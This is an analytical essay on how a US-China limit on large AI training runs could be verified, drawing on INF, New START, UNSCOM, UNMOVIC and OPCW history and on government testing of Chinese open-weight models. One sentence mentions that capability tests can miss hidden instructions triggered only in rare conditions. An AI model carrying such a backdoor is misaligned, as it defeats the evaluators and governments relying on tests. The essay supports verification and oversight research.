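Even with these rights in writing, the Americans depended on their hosts. Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents, equipment and operating procedures for the X-ray system, CargoScan, which was still not working in June 1989, a year after the treaty took effect. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviets raised new objections in February 1990 about X-ray safety, joint procedures and the storage of the magnetic tapes. On 1 March they refused to let the Americans scan a missile leaving the plant. Its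 railcar stayed in a building inside the American compound, under constant watch, until the Soviets announced on 9 March that they were moving it out. The American commander had it photographed and asked the Soviets to open the canister, which they did. Two more missiles left that day after only manual checks.

The American secretary of state, James Baker, protested to the Soviet foreign minister. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the administration feared conservative critics would use the episode against new arms treaties. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what CargoScan could do under the treaty. CargoScan was scanning railcars by the end of March. The two governments wanted the treaty to work and could settle a dispute about equipment within a month. The Americans also had another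 way to check the first missile, but no comparable way to see inside the next two.

The Los Angeles Times commentary *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* argued that on-site inspection had been oversold and might prove the new treaty's main weakness. Later events give the argument some support. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States announced that Russia had broken the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States reached that finding through its own intelligence. Inspectors at Votkinsk, who were looking for ballistic missiles at one factory, would have been badly placed to detect such a missile. Russia denied the violation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

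### How New START worked and how it stopped

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two countries exchanged data twice a year on the number and location of their missiles, launchers and bombers, rather than stationing inspectors at factories. Each missile and bomber had its own identification number, and the two governments notified each other when weapons moved or changed status, eventually sending more than 25,000 of these messages.

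Each side could inspect the other's bases and facilities up to 18 times a year, including ten visits to bases with deployed weapons. On these visits, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile at the base carried. The inspectors picked one missile, and the hosts exposed its front end with the warheads covered. The inspectors could then count the covered objects and compare the total with the declaration without seeing the warheads. This made a false declaration risky, even though most missiles at the base stayed closed.

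The visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, and in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, it suspended its part in New START's transparency arrangements, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* recounts. The United States withheld its own data and notifications in response. Russia said it would still observe the treaty's limits, but American satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

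Reciprocal inspection gives each side a reason to admit the other's inspectors, since a side that refuses them loses its own access to the other. That reason was too weak once a war had damaged the whole relationship. An American-Chinese rule on training runs would face the same risk, because a crisis over Taiwan could end inspections even if neither side had cheated.

### What a rival could see of a training run

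To check the rule on training runs, American analysts would first look for Chinese sites that could host a run above the threshold. Power lines, transformers and cooling equipment are hard to hide from satellites, and they give a rough upper limit on how much computing a building can do.

In an invented example, the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A 140-megawatt site could then run 100,000 chips and reach the threshold in about 29 days, while a 5-megawatt site would need more than two years. Washington could therefore give less attention to isolated small sites, although 28 of them working on one run would match the large one. The estimate also depends on which chips a site uses. If they were twice as efficient as the analysts assumed, the large site would need only two weeks.

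The satellite cannot show what the chips at the large site did in those 29 days. They could have trained one model above the threshold, trained several smaller ones or answered questions from millions of users. All of these draw a great deal of power and use the same chips. Very fine measurements of the power supply might distinguish training from other uses, because the chips in a large run tend to pause and restart together, but a satellite cannot take such measurements and batteries can smooth out the pattern. Human sources or intercepted messages might reveal what a laboratory is doing, but neither is dependable enough to base routine checks on.

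Analysts would also want to know how many covered chips China has. American export records help less with Chinese chips. *China's full-stack AI ecosystem matures*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported in December 2026 that the food-delivery company Meituan had trained a model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, and that China Telecom had livestreamed the status of more than 8,000 chips for three days during a training run. The operator chooses what such a broadcast shows, so it cannot rule out another cluster elsewhere.

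The old promises about satellites would need some adaptation. A ban on interference could protect satellites that photograph data centres, and a ban on concealment could stop operators from disguising a building's power supply. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect governments to keep doing some monitoring of power, chips and cloud services themselves, and they suggest that a multilateral AI treaty should also protect this monitoring. But governments are unlikely to promise not to interfere with foreign hackers. START treated the encryption of missile telemetry as concealment, but an AI treaty could not easily do the same for encryption in data centres, because companies encrypt their traffic for ordinary security.

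### Testing a rival's published models

The United States already examines Chinese AI without asking China's permission. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests open-weight Chinese models, which anyone can download and run. The evaluations here appeared under that name, but the government has since renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described the change as recent in October 2026.

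CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how this works. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran them on servers it controlled. Because CAISI sent no questions to Z.ai's own service, Z.ai could not watch the tests or substitute another model. CAISI used the settings Z.ai recommended and reproduced the company's published results on two tests, to make sure that a low score on other tests would not come from a faulty set-up.

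Independent testing can produce considerably different results from a developer's own. By the developer's figures, DeepSeek V4 Pro was roughly level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight months. The model did well in mathematics, but it scored 44% on a non-public test of rewriting software in another programming language, compared with 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not pick those that made DeepSeek look bad.

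CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran the latest evaluation together. They tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before its weights were public (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

| Model | How the evaluators ran it | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (evaluation published May 2026) | Public weights on cloud chips | About eight months behind the leading American models |
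| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Public weights on CAISI's own servers | Overall ability similar to an American model released in December 2025 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026, updated August) | A hosting arrangement that allowed only some of the tests | On average reached step 17 of 32 in a simulated attack on a company network; the best American models reached 28.5 |

The evaluators knew less about Kimi K3 because they had less access to it. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability came from a single set of 41 tasks, so it had a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models. Results for the same model can also vary between assessments. On that set of tasks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's July assessment and 24% in the joint one published six days later, presumably because of a difference in set-up. If an agreement had set a limit of 22%, GLM-5.2 would have been under it in the first assessment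 and over it in the second.

Published weights can give a rough idea of how much computation went into a model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter (a number the model uses at a given step) per token (a word or part of a word in the training data). The China Telecom model in the Global Times report has about 17 billion active parameters, so it would need nearly a quadrillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, far more than developers are known to use. An American analyst could therefore be fairly sure that its main training run had stayed below the invented threshold. But the weights do not reveal discarded runs or models that a laboratory keeps private. China could also end this access by telling its companies to stop publishing weights.

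Even a published model may behave in unexpected ways. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that the behaviour and security properties of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A capability test can miss a hidden instruction that takes effect only in rare conditions.

CAISI is independent of the Chinese developers it examines, but not of the American government. Its duties, listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include assessing adversaries' AI and working to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. In June 2026, officials told it to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Its reports on Chinese models resumed in July. In a letter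 to the commerce secretary, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. He also noted that one head of the agency had been removed after four days and another had resigned after three months.

Such interference makes it hard to know what a missing finding means. It affects published findings less, because other people can download the same models and repeat the public tests, though not the ones CAISI keeps secret so that developers cannot train models on the answers. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. It pointed to an independent index that also put Chinese models behind, but in which the gap between the two countries had stayed fairly constant instead of widening.

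A government may also disregard its own evaluators. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models lagging, yet many Americans still describe China as catching up or about to win. Qian attributes this partly to fear that China has an advantage the tests miss. If that is right, a clean report from American inspectors at Chinese data centres might not reassure Washington, which could still fear a hidden advantage at sites the inspectors had not visited.

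### Why access can make a state less safe

The conditions at Votkinsk, where the Americans could watch the gate but not enter the plant, reflect a general problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that monitoring is the main reason states seldom negotiate a balance of weapons, even though a deal would be cheaper than reaching the same balance by arming. A state has to reveal enough to show that it is complying, but the same information may help a rival to attack it. They find this problem in the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War, in the great-power arms competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

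They argue that an agreement is possible only if the least access that would convince the watching state is no greater than the most that the watched state can safely allow. Satellites helped in the Cold War because they provided much of the evidence without any further access, so the watching state needed less access to be convinced. If a rival can use what it learns to plan an attack, the watched state can safely allow little access, and even two states that both want limits may find no level that suits them.

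Data centres could easily have a low S. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a summary of a seminar by Vaynman, notes that monitoring data can reveal other capabilities or targets. An inspector who confirms how many chips a Chinese site holds also learns how valuable a target it would be for sabotage. Details of how a laboratory connects its chips might help American companies compete, whether or not they help the American military.

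*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why some technologies are worse than others in this respect. The difference depends on how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and on how closely the technology is integrated into the civilian economy and other military work. When uses are hard to tell apart, the verifier needs to look more closely, so A rises. When the technology is highly integrated, a close look exposes more secrets, so S falls. AI chips have both problems, unlike missile silos.

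The rule on training runs avoids part of this difficulty because it applies to any large run, civilian or military, so the verifier has to establish how much computation the run used but doesn't have to judge what the model is for. But the integration problem remains, because the same cluster may also do secret work.

Better technology does not necessarily help. More powerful analysis lets a verifier reach a conclusion from less evidence, which lowers A, but it also lets a rival extract more secrets from the same evidence, which lowers S. War on the Rocks gives the example of reports that give only total chip use. A series of these reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and, combined with satellite images, hiring and publications, might show when its next model is due. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them again years later with better AI.

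The missile treaties used early versions of the filterable monitoring that the article calls for, which separates the compliance signal from other secrets. At Votkinsk, compliance depended on the size of a missile stage, and under New START, covers let inspectors count warheads without seeing their design. The Soviet objection to the CargoScan tapes also concerned what information the other side would keep. Computing does not yet have an equally simple measurement. The total number of operations in a run might work, but the verifier would have to trust the records behind that total and know that they included every chip, which again creates a demand for wider access. Engineers have proposed information barriers, devices that release only an agreed answer, but both governments would have to trust the devices.

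### Should rivals do the checking?

Rival states have a strong motive to detect cheating and will pay to look for it. The head of the American inspection agency reportedly thought the United States had sometimes engaged in technological "overkill" under the INF Treaty. A less worried verifier might not have used the X-ray machine. States also judge compliance for themselves. The United States did not need an international body's vote to conclude that the Russian cruise missile broke the treaty, and Russia could not have blocked that conclusion.

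The same motive makes false accusations more likely, particularly when the evidence is secret. In August 1997, a seismic event near Russia's nuclear test site on Novaya Zemlya looked at first like a hidden test. Data from an international network of sensors helped to identify it as an earthquake under the Kara Sea. An unexplained rise in power use at a Chinese data centre could cause a similar alarm, but computing has no comparable network whose records could settle the matter. China would also have good reason to suspect that an accusation was a pretext for tighter export controls.

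Spying is harder to prevent when the inspectors work for a rival's government. At Votkinsk, Soviet officials managed the risk by keeping American inspectors on a site of about 2.5 acres, which they could leave only with a day's notice and an escort. Escorts are less useful in a data centre, where the valuable information may be in the logs the inspectors have come to read. American inspectors with enough expertise might also have worked for competitors of the laboratory they are inspecting, or might hope to join them later.

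States without satellites or large intelligence services would have to rely on what Washington or Beijing told them. Commercial satellite images now let smaller countries see the outside of a data centre, and any government with skilled staff and enough chips can test an open-weight model, as Britain and the United States have done, but neither method would let them check a secret training run. European countries that hosted American missiles were not parties to the INF Treaty, but they had to admit Soviet inspectors under it and signed a separate agreement with the United States to allow this. Countries that host American or Chinese chips might be asked for the same access, and would have reason to want a share in the findings in return.

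## International bodies as verifiers

An international inspectorate would let countries without their own satellites share in the findings. Its inspectors would work for an organisation that the member states run together, rather than for the US or Chinese government. The IAEA checks nuclear material this way, and the OPCW checks chemical plants. Governments pay for both bodies, choose their leaders and can turn away individual inspectors, so the bodies' independence depends on rules about how governments may use those powers.

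### How states built the IAEA and the OPCW

States founded both the IAEA and the OPCW by treaty. The IAEA's statute, which opened for signature in October 1956, made the agency a separate legal entity, so it reports to the United Nations but is not one of its organs. The OPCW began work in 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes much the same structure in each. All members meet in an assembly, a smaller board of states oversees the work, and a director-general runs the secretariat that employs the inspectors.

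| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Governing board | 35 states | 41 states |
| Choice of director-general | The board appoints and the assembly approves, for four years | The assembly appoints on the board's recommendation, for four years, renewable once |
| Regular income | Contributions from members, on a scale modelled on the UN's | Contributions from members, on a modified UN scale |
| A state's right to refuse an inspector | The agency needs the state's consent to each inspector, and the state may object later | The state has 30 days to reject a name, and may object later with 30 days' notice |
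| Limit on that right | The director-general can take repeated refusals to the board | The state cannot remove anyone from a team once it has notice of the inspection |

IAEA staff may not "seek or receive instructions" from anyone outside the agency, and each member promises not to try to influence them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has almost the same rule. But the IAEA statute also puts the director-general under the control of the board, so the staff, though protected from any one government, still answer to governments as a group.

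The IAEA's board proposes the budget, the assembly approves it by a two-thirds majority, and every member owes a fixed share. A member loses its vote only once it owes two years' contributions, so a large contributor can withhold money to apply pressure for some time before it is penalized. The IAEA can also accept voluntary gifts, which go into a general fund that the board spends with the assembly's approval. Donors have no right to direct their gifts, but the agency may still consider a donor's wishes if it hopes for another gift.

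IAEA inspectors' rights depend on the agency's agreement with each country. On paper, inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" they need to account for the material in their charge, but the IAEA's model for agreements under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is much narrower. It allows the agency to ask only for the minimum information it needs, and a state can insist that inspectors study sensitive designs on the state's premises. The agency must also give at least 24 hours' notice for some inspections and a week for others, and Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) argues that this makes the visits hardly surprising. By the end of 2025, 144 countries had brought into force an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, sometimes at two hours' notice.

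Under the model agreement, the agency also may not pass what it learns to another state, and it can publish even a summary only if the board decides to and the states concerned agree. An inspected state can therefore limit what the public learns, but it cannot keep a suspected violation from the board, which can report it to all members and to the UN Security Council.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets detailed rules for inspection visits. The host must help the team reach the site within 12 hours of its arrival in the country. Inspectors choose which items to examine, have diplomatic immunity and may send coded messages to headquarters. They can interview anyone who works at the plant, but a government representative sits in and may object to a question. The team can record any refusal in its report. Inspectors may not operate the plant themselves,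 so they must ask the host's staff to run any process they need to see. In a data centre, the equivalent would be watching an operator type commands, so the inspectors would need enough skill to know whether the commands did what the operator claimed.

### What a state gains by refusing an inspector

The right to refuse named inspectors gives a state some protection against spies, but it also lets the state remove the inspectors most likely to catch a violation. In 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of about a third of the core group of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors in the country, including experts on uranium enrichment. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, condemned the decision but acknowledged that Iran's safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

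An AI inspectorate would be especially vulnerable to states refusing inspectors, because few people understand the largest computing clusters and many of those who do are American or Chinese. If China refused every American and the United States refused every Chinese inspector, the secretariat would have to find its experts elsewhere. Under the chemical weapons rules, a state need not give a reason for an objection, but it must accept enough inspectors for the secretariat to rotate its teams. The director-general can also take a dispute to the board. An AI agreement could also limit the number of refusals each year.

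### Accounting for chips as the IAEA accounts for uranium

The IAEA's central method is accounting. Each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors check them against independent measurements. For each area, the agency then states how much material is unaccounted for over a given period, with a margin of error. It aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" early enough to matter, so small discrepancies do not automatically count as cheating.

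Chip time could be treated similarly. The hypothetical 100,000-chip site from the satellite example has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If verified records account for 70 million, the other 2 million would be enough for about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 3% of a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so an inspector might ask for an explanation without suspecting a hidden training run.

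The same method works less well for a whole country. With ten million such chips, a 1% error would leave 72 million chip-hours in doubt every month, enough for a run slightly above the threshold. Errors at different sites would partly cancel out, and a developer could not easily combine scattered idle minutes into one run. But a national total would be a poor test of compliance, so inspectors would need a separate account of chip-hours for each connected cluster.

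### UNSCOM: inspectors on loan

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq did so. UNSCOM had exceptionally strong rights of access, but it started with no staff. It relied mainly on people whom national governments lent and paid, according to the organisational plan for its successor (United Nations, 2000).

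This caused trouble almost immediately. During one of the first controversial inspections, in 1991, American team leaders reported what they were finding directly to Washington. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM, told Barton Gellman of the Washington Post that he had reacted strongly and stopped it.

A more serious case involved UNSCOM's remote cameras, which eventually covered more than 300 Iraqi sites. At first, inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported that the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives, and that they had hidden antennas inside them. The antennas intercepted microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their forces. The messages helped American military planners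 but generally had nothing to do with banned weapons.

According to Gellman's sources, neither Ekeus nor his successor, Richard Butler, knew about the antennas, although the CIA had told their American deputy. UNSCOM's director of operations, an American air force colonel, clashed repeatedly with the chief engineer, who disclosed very little about the work. The United States eventually recalled the colonel. American officials said they had considered the danger of discrediting international arms control, but thought the stakes were high and discovery unlikely. They also wanted a source of intelligence that did not depend on a multinational body.

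The account relies on documents and on officials who spoke anonymously. Ekeus doubted the account because Iraqi technicians constantly took the relays apart and should have noticed anything unusual. A White House spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* said everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not comment on whether UNSCOM had not been informed.

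UNSCOM's leaders did know about another eavesdropping operation, which used commercial scanners to pick up radio conversations between Iraqis hiding weapons from inspectors. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, distinguished the two operations by whether UNSCOM knew about them and whether they served its mandate. Even the approved operation was hard to confine to weapons, because the Iraqi units that concealed them also protected Saddam Hussein. The same intercepts could help inspectors find a missile and help Washington undermine the government. Gellman (1999) reported in January of that year that the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, had seen evidence he found convincing that inspectors had helped with such an effort.

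Iraq had already barred UNSCOM when these reports appeared, following American and British air strikes in December 1998. It had for years accused the inspectors of spying, and had used the charge to justify expelling Americans from the teams. The reports made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. France called for inspections that did not rely on officials lent by governments, according to RFE/RL.

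UNSCOM was independent of Iraq, but its staff and equipment left it exposed to the United States. There is little sign that this made its weapons findings false. In March 1999, a review panel drawn mostly from UNSCOM and the IAEA agreed that most of Iraq's banned programmes were gone and that important gaps remained, especially on biological weapons. But UNSCOM failed to protect Iraq's unrelated military secrets, and inspections that leak such information give even a compliant state a reason to refuse them. China would have the same concern about American technicians installing monitors in its data centres. If Gellman's account is right, letting the host examine the equipment would not be enough, since Iraq's engineers had handled the relays without discovering the antennas.

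### What UNMOVIC repaired

The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) replaced UNSCOM in December 1999. The UN plan for the new body made most of its staff UN employees, who were barred from taking instructions from governments. Experts paid by governments could work there only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval. UNMOVIC also took over the main responsibility for training. Its chairman, Hans Blix, promised that intelligence would flow only one way, from governments to the inspectors.

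Accounts differ on how far recruitment changed. The Mail & Guardian reported that governments had supplied about half the staff, while a British minister told the UK Parliament that the UN recruited everyone directly and did not have to tell the British government when it hired a British citizen. Governments may have suggested candidates whom the UN then employed. That would improve on UNSCOM's system, although someone who expects to return to a ministry might still want to please it. Americans made up 10% of the team.

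Iraq itself paid for the inspections. According to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts*, the money came from a small share of Iraqi oil revenue that passed through a UN programme. Because Iraq could not withhold its payment after an unwelcome report, funding the inspections did not give it control over them.

The reforms led to a loss of expertise, which can happen when governments try to make a verifier look more neutral. By April 2000, about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, taking much of their experience with them. The Washington Institute reported that some members of the Security Council also wanted to placate Iraq by keeping experienced arms-control specialists out of the new body, and that Blix was resisting them.

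UNMOVIC did well once Iraq admitted it in late 2002. It carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in 111 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *LOOKING BACK*, by the verification specialist Trevor Findlay. Iraq did not keep the inspectors out of any site, but it obstructed private interviews with scientists and left about 100 questions unanswered. The inspectors found missiles that exceeded the permitted range but no hidden chemical or biological arsenal. After the invasion, an American-led survey group had relatively free access to the country for more than six times as long and did not overturn those conclusions.

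Findlay's warm praise for UNMOVIC reflects his support for a permanent UN inspectorate, but the later American search is unusually good evidence that the inspectors were right. Their employment terms protected them from pressure by individual governments, but could not make Washington believe the inspectors or keep UNMOVIC open. The Security Council closed it in 2007, and plans to preserve its expertise in a broader inspection agency came to nothing, as The Herald reported.

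### The removal of José Bustani

The OPCW's weak point was the director-general's job. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became its first director-general in May 1997. In 2000, a year before his term ended, member states reappointed him by acclamation until May 2005. In February 2002, the American representative criticised his management and asked him to resign. The United States, a major contributor to the OPCW's budget, then tried to remove him.

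Migalhas' *Afastamento ilegal* (2003) reproduces the later judgment that describes these events. On 21 March, the United States put a motion of no confidence in Bustani to the OPCW's Executive Council. The motion needed 28 votes, two-thirds of the council's 41 members, but got 17, with 5 against and 18 abstentions. Washington then requested a special session of the full membership, which the Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to obtain with the support of a third of the others. On 22 April, 48 states, fewer than half of those present, voted to dismiss Bustani immediately, with 7 against and 43 abstentions.

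The United States justified the dismissal by accusing Bustani of poor financial management, a lack of transparency and damage to staff morale. The OPCW later argued that members had doubts when they reappointed him but had no other candidate. Bustani said the members had given in to political pressure, and alleged that Washington had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. He also believed the United States wanted him removed because he was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there and complicated the case for war.

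Bustani took the case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no authority over the case, because a director-general was not an ordinary staff member and the member states had made a political decision. The judges disagreed, holding that ending an international official's appointment early was an administrative decision even if the organisation's highest body had taken it for political reasons.

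The tribunal found Bustani's dismissal unlawful. A fixed term helps protect the head of an organisation from political pressure only if the members cannot end it whenever they like. The tribunal accepted that grave misconduct might justify removal, but only after the official had defended the case before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had received no such hearing, and the stated reason for dismissing him was little more than a lack of confidence.

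In July 2003 the tribunal set the decision aside and ordered the OPCW to pay Bustani's salary for the rest of his term, €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. It did not rule on the alleged American threat over funding, since it had already found enough reason to decide for him. Bustani had not asked for his job back, and his successor had been in office for a year.

The dismissal exposed a weakness in the director-general's security of tenure and, if the allegation about contributions was true, in the funding as well. It did not affect the inspectors' legal rights of access, and nothing in the judgment suggests that anyone altered an inspection finding. It more likely harmed later leaders, who had seen what could happen to a director-general who fell out with a large contributor.

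The ruling only partly fixed this. *Casenote*, a legal commentary, says that on one reading the ruling took the law in a new direction, because a tribunal had claimed to overturn a decision by an organisation's full membership. That gives future directors-general a stronger legal position. But the organisation paid the compensation, so the governments that voted for the dismissal bore little of the cost, and a determined majority could do the same again. An AI agreement could offer better protection by including the tribunal's conditions in its text and suspending any dismissal until an independent panel had ruled. It would also need to limit how quickly a large contributor could withdraw funding.

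### The case for an "IAEA for AI"

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" vary. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, lists OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among those who have suggested the agency as a model, and notes that many versions would also set safety standards and share the benefits of AI. As an argument about verification alone, the case runs as follows:

1. Several states will host chips that the agreement covers, and many more will want to know how those chips are used.
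2. If each state sends its own inspectors, the number of inspecting relationships will become unmanageable.
3. A common secretariat can inspect each host once on behalf of everyone.
4. Its findings will be harder to dismiss as partisan, because no single government employs the inspectors.
5. An agreement with many members should therefore give the work to an international body.

The logistical argument for a common secretariat is sound when an agreement has enough members. If ten of an agreement's 40 members hosted covered clusters, each host might have to receive inspectors from 39 other states. That makes 390 inspection relationships, compared with ten if a secretariat did the inspecting. An agreement between the United States and China alone would have only two, so a secretariat would save very little work.

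The argument for an international body depends more on its credibility in the American-Chinese case, and the record in Iraq supports the claim of credibility only with conditions. UNSCOM was a UN body, but Iraq could still accuse it of spying, and the accusation was partly correct. UNMOVIC was better protected from individual governments, and its main findings survived a hostile check. An international body is therefore harder to dismiss if it actually controls its own staff and equipment, though a powerful state may still reject its findings.

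Andersson Sundén and colleagues accept this case for a multilateral treaty but do not want to give the IAEA the extra work. They propose a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, partly because the OPCW has experience with industry. A new body could hire for the task from the start, but it would have to develop the trust and working habits that the older organisations have built up over decades.

### Would the nuclear model fit AI?

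Like chips, uranium has both peaceful and military uses. The IAEA deals with this by tracking the material, without having to judge whether each reactor is worthwhile, and the rule on training runs does much the same with computation. This similarity weighs against critics' argument that the comparison with weapons inspections is undermined because chips are general-purpose.

*An IAEA for AI*, an open letter by the blogger cknoll (June 2026), makes this defence in more detail. Advanced chips pass through a few factories and already have serial numbers. Features built into them might one day confirm, without revealing the model or its data, that a run above the threshold took place. This would answer much of the objection if the features could withstand attempts to cheat, which Baker and colleagues doubt for now. Inspectors would also have less physical evidence than they do in nuclear inspections.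 Nuclear work can leave traces that the IAEA finds by sampling the surroundings, but a finished computation may leave nothing useful unless someone kept a record. This defence also would not help an agreement that banned dangerous capabilities instead of monitoring computation.

Technical change is a harder problem because AI develops in cycles of 6 to 24 months, and international organisations usually move more slowly. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, the IAEA started work on stronger inspection rules in 1993 and adopted them as a model protocol in 1997. Those four years would span two to eight AI cycles. Each state also had to accept the protocol separately, and some still have not.

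Defenders can reply that the treaty could set out the duty to declare large runs and leave technical details, such as the threshold and the list of covered chips, for the governing board to update. The IAEA's board makes most decisions by simple majority, whereas two-thirds of the members must accept an amendment to the statute under their own constitutional procedures. Wasil and colleagues also recommend strong technical expertise within the governing body, so that it can keep up with new developments. Letting the board update the rules would make them faster to change, but states would have to accept obligations they had not seen when they signed. The United States and China would probably insist on a veto over such changes, and either could then block an urgent one.

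Wasil raises the political objection that there is no agreed threat from AI. Governments had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki before they created the IAEA, but experts still disagree about whether, when and how advanced AI might cause a comparable catastrophe. States that do not share a view of the danger may be unwilling to pay for inspectors or let them into sensitive sites.

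Governments may not have to agree on the danger before they set up an international body, however. The IAEA existed for more than a decade before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it its best-known task, and it attracted members partly by promising help with nuclear energy. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could likewise offer members access to safe and useful applications. The letter in *An IAEA for AI* argues that building a trusted institution usually takes about ten years, longer than developing a way to verify compliance, so governments should set up the institution first and have it begin by developing the verification method. The IAEA's history makes this plausible for a research and standards body, but is much weaker support for giving inspectors access to data centres before governments have agreed what the inspectors are looking for.

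### Hiring inspectors whom AI companies would also like to hire

Senior AI engineers may earn many times as much as inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that the OPCW already loses experienced people because it limits inspectors to seven years of service. A similar limit for AI inspectors would also push them to look for their next job, and the obvious employers might be the companies they had been inspecting.

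Higher salaries would be affordable in principle. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and paying that many people what senior AI engineers may earn, $500,000 to $3 million each, would cost $50 million to $300 million a year. The lower figure is less than the OPCW's 2020 budget of about €71 million, and both are small compared with the cost of a large data centre. But it would be hard to persuade governments to pay some international officials several times as much as others, including the director-general who manages them.

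UNMOVIC's roster of experts offers a partial alternative. At the time of Findlay's article, it listed 383 trained experts, only 33 of whom were permanent staff in New York. The others could keep their usual jobs and join an inspection on a temporary UN contract. An AI body could use such a roster for specialised questions, such as whether a cluster's network was suited to a particular training run. University researchers and engineers from countries without leading laboratories might accept temporary contracts more readily than senior staff at OpenAI.

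The roster would only partly solve the problem, because experts who normally work for an AI company would bring that company's interests with them. If companies lent engineers to the inspectorate and kept paying them, they would recreate UNSCOM's staffing system with private employers in place of governments. Temporary contracts therefore need rules on outside income and on which sites an expert may inspect. Those rules would leave fewer candidates, but they would be easier to enforce than a promise of loyalty to the organisation.

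### Could AI companies provide the seed money?

*An IAEA for AI* proposes that Anthropic contribute about $1 billion to start an AI inspectorate. The letter responds to a call from Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, two writers at the Anthropic Institute, for ways to verify a possible slowdown in AI development. The contribution would cover an organisation the size of the OPCW for roughly twelve years at the OPCW's 2020 level of spending. The money could also let the inspectorate hire good engineers before its members had agreed on regular contributions.

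The obvious objection to company funding is capture, in which a regulated company gains influence over the body meant to check it. The letter compares this danger to concerns about the Gates Foundation, a leading funder of the World Health Organization, setting the WHO's agenda. An AI company would have a more direct conflict of interest, because the agency might inspect the company's training runs. Even if the company made no demands, staff might hesitate to publish a damaging report about a donor whose next payment they needed.

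cknoll suggests two safeguards. Every company that wanted recognition as a legitimate developer of leading AI models would have to contribute, so that no single donor could dominate. The first contribution would also stay in escrow, an account under the control of a third party, until a set number of other contributors had joined. This second measure would spare Anthropic from paying alone while its competitors benefited.

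These safeguards address dependence on one company better than dependence on the industry. Ten AI companies that compete fiercely may still all prefer a high reporting threshold or fewer inspections. The proposal would also offer contributors a part in writing the rules, which is the kind of influence the capture objection is about, and would make the agency's income depend on the companies whose legitimacy it was supposed to judge.

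A safer version could follow UNMOVIC's funding model. Iraq provided the money but could not stop the payments or choose the inspectors. AI companies could similarly pay a compulsory charge, which governments would collect and pass to the agency, or make a single irrevocable gift. Neither payment should give the companies a seat on the governing board. A permanent fund of $1 billion that earned 4% a year above inflation would provide $40 million annually, about half the OPCW's 2020 budget, without further donations.

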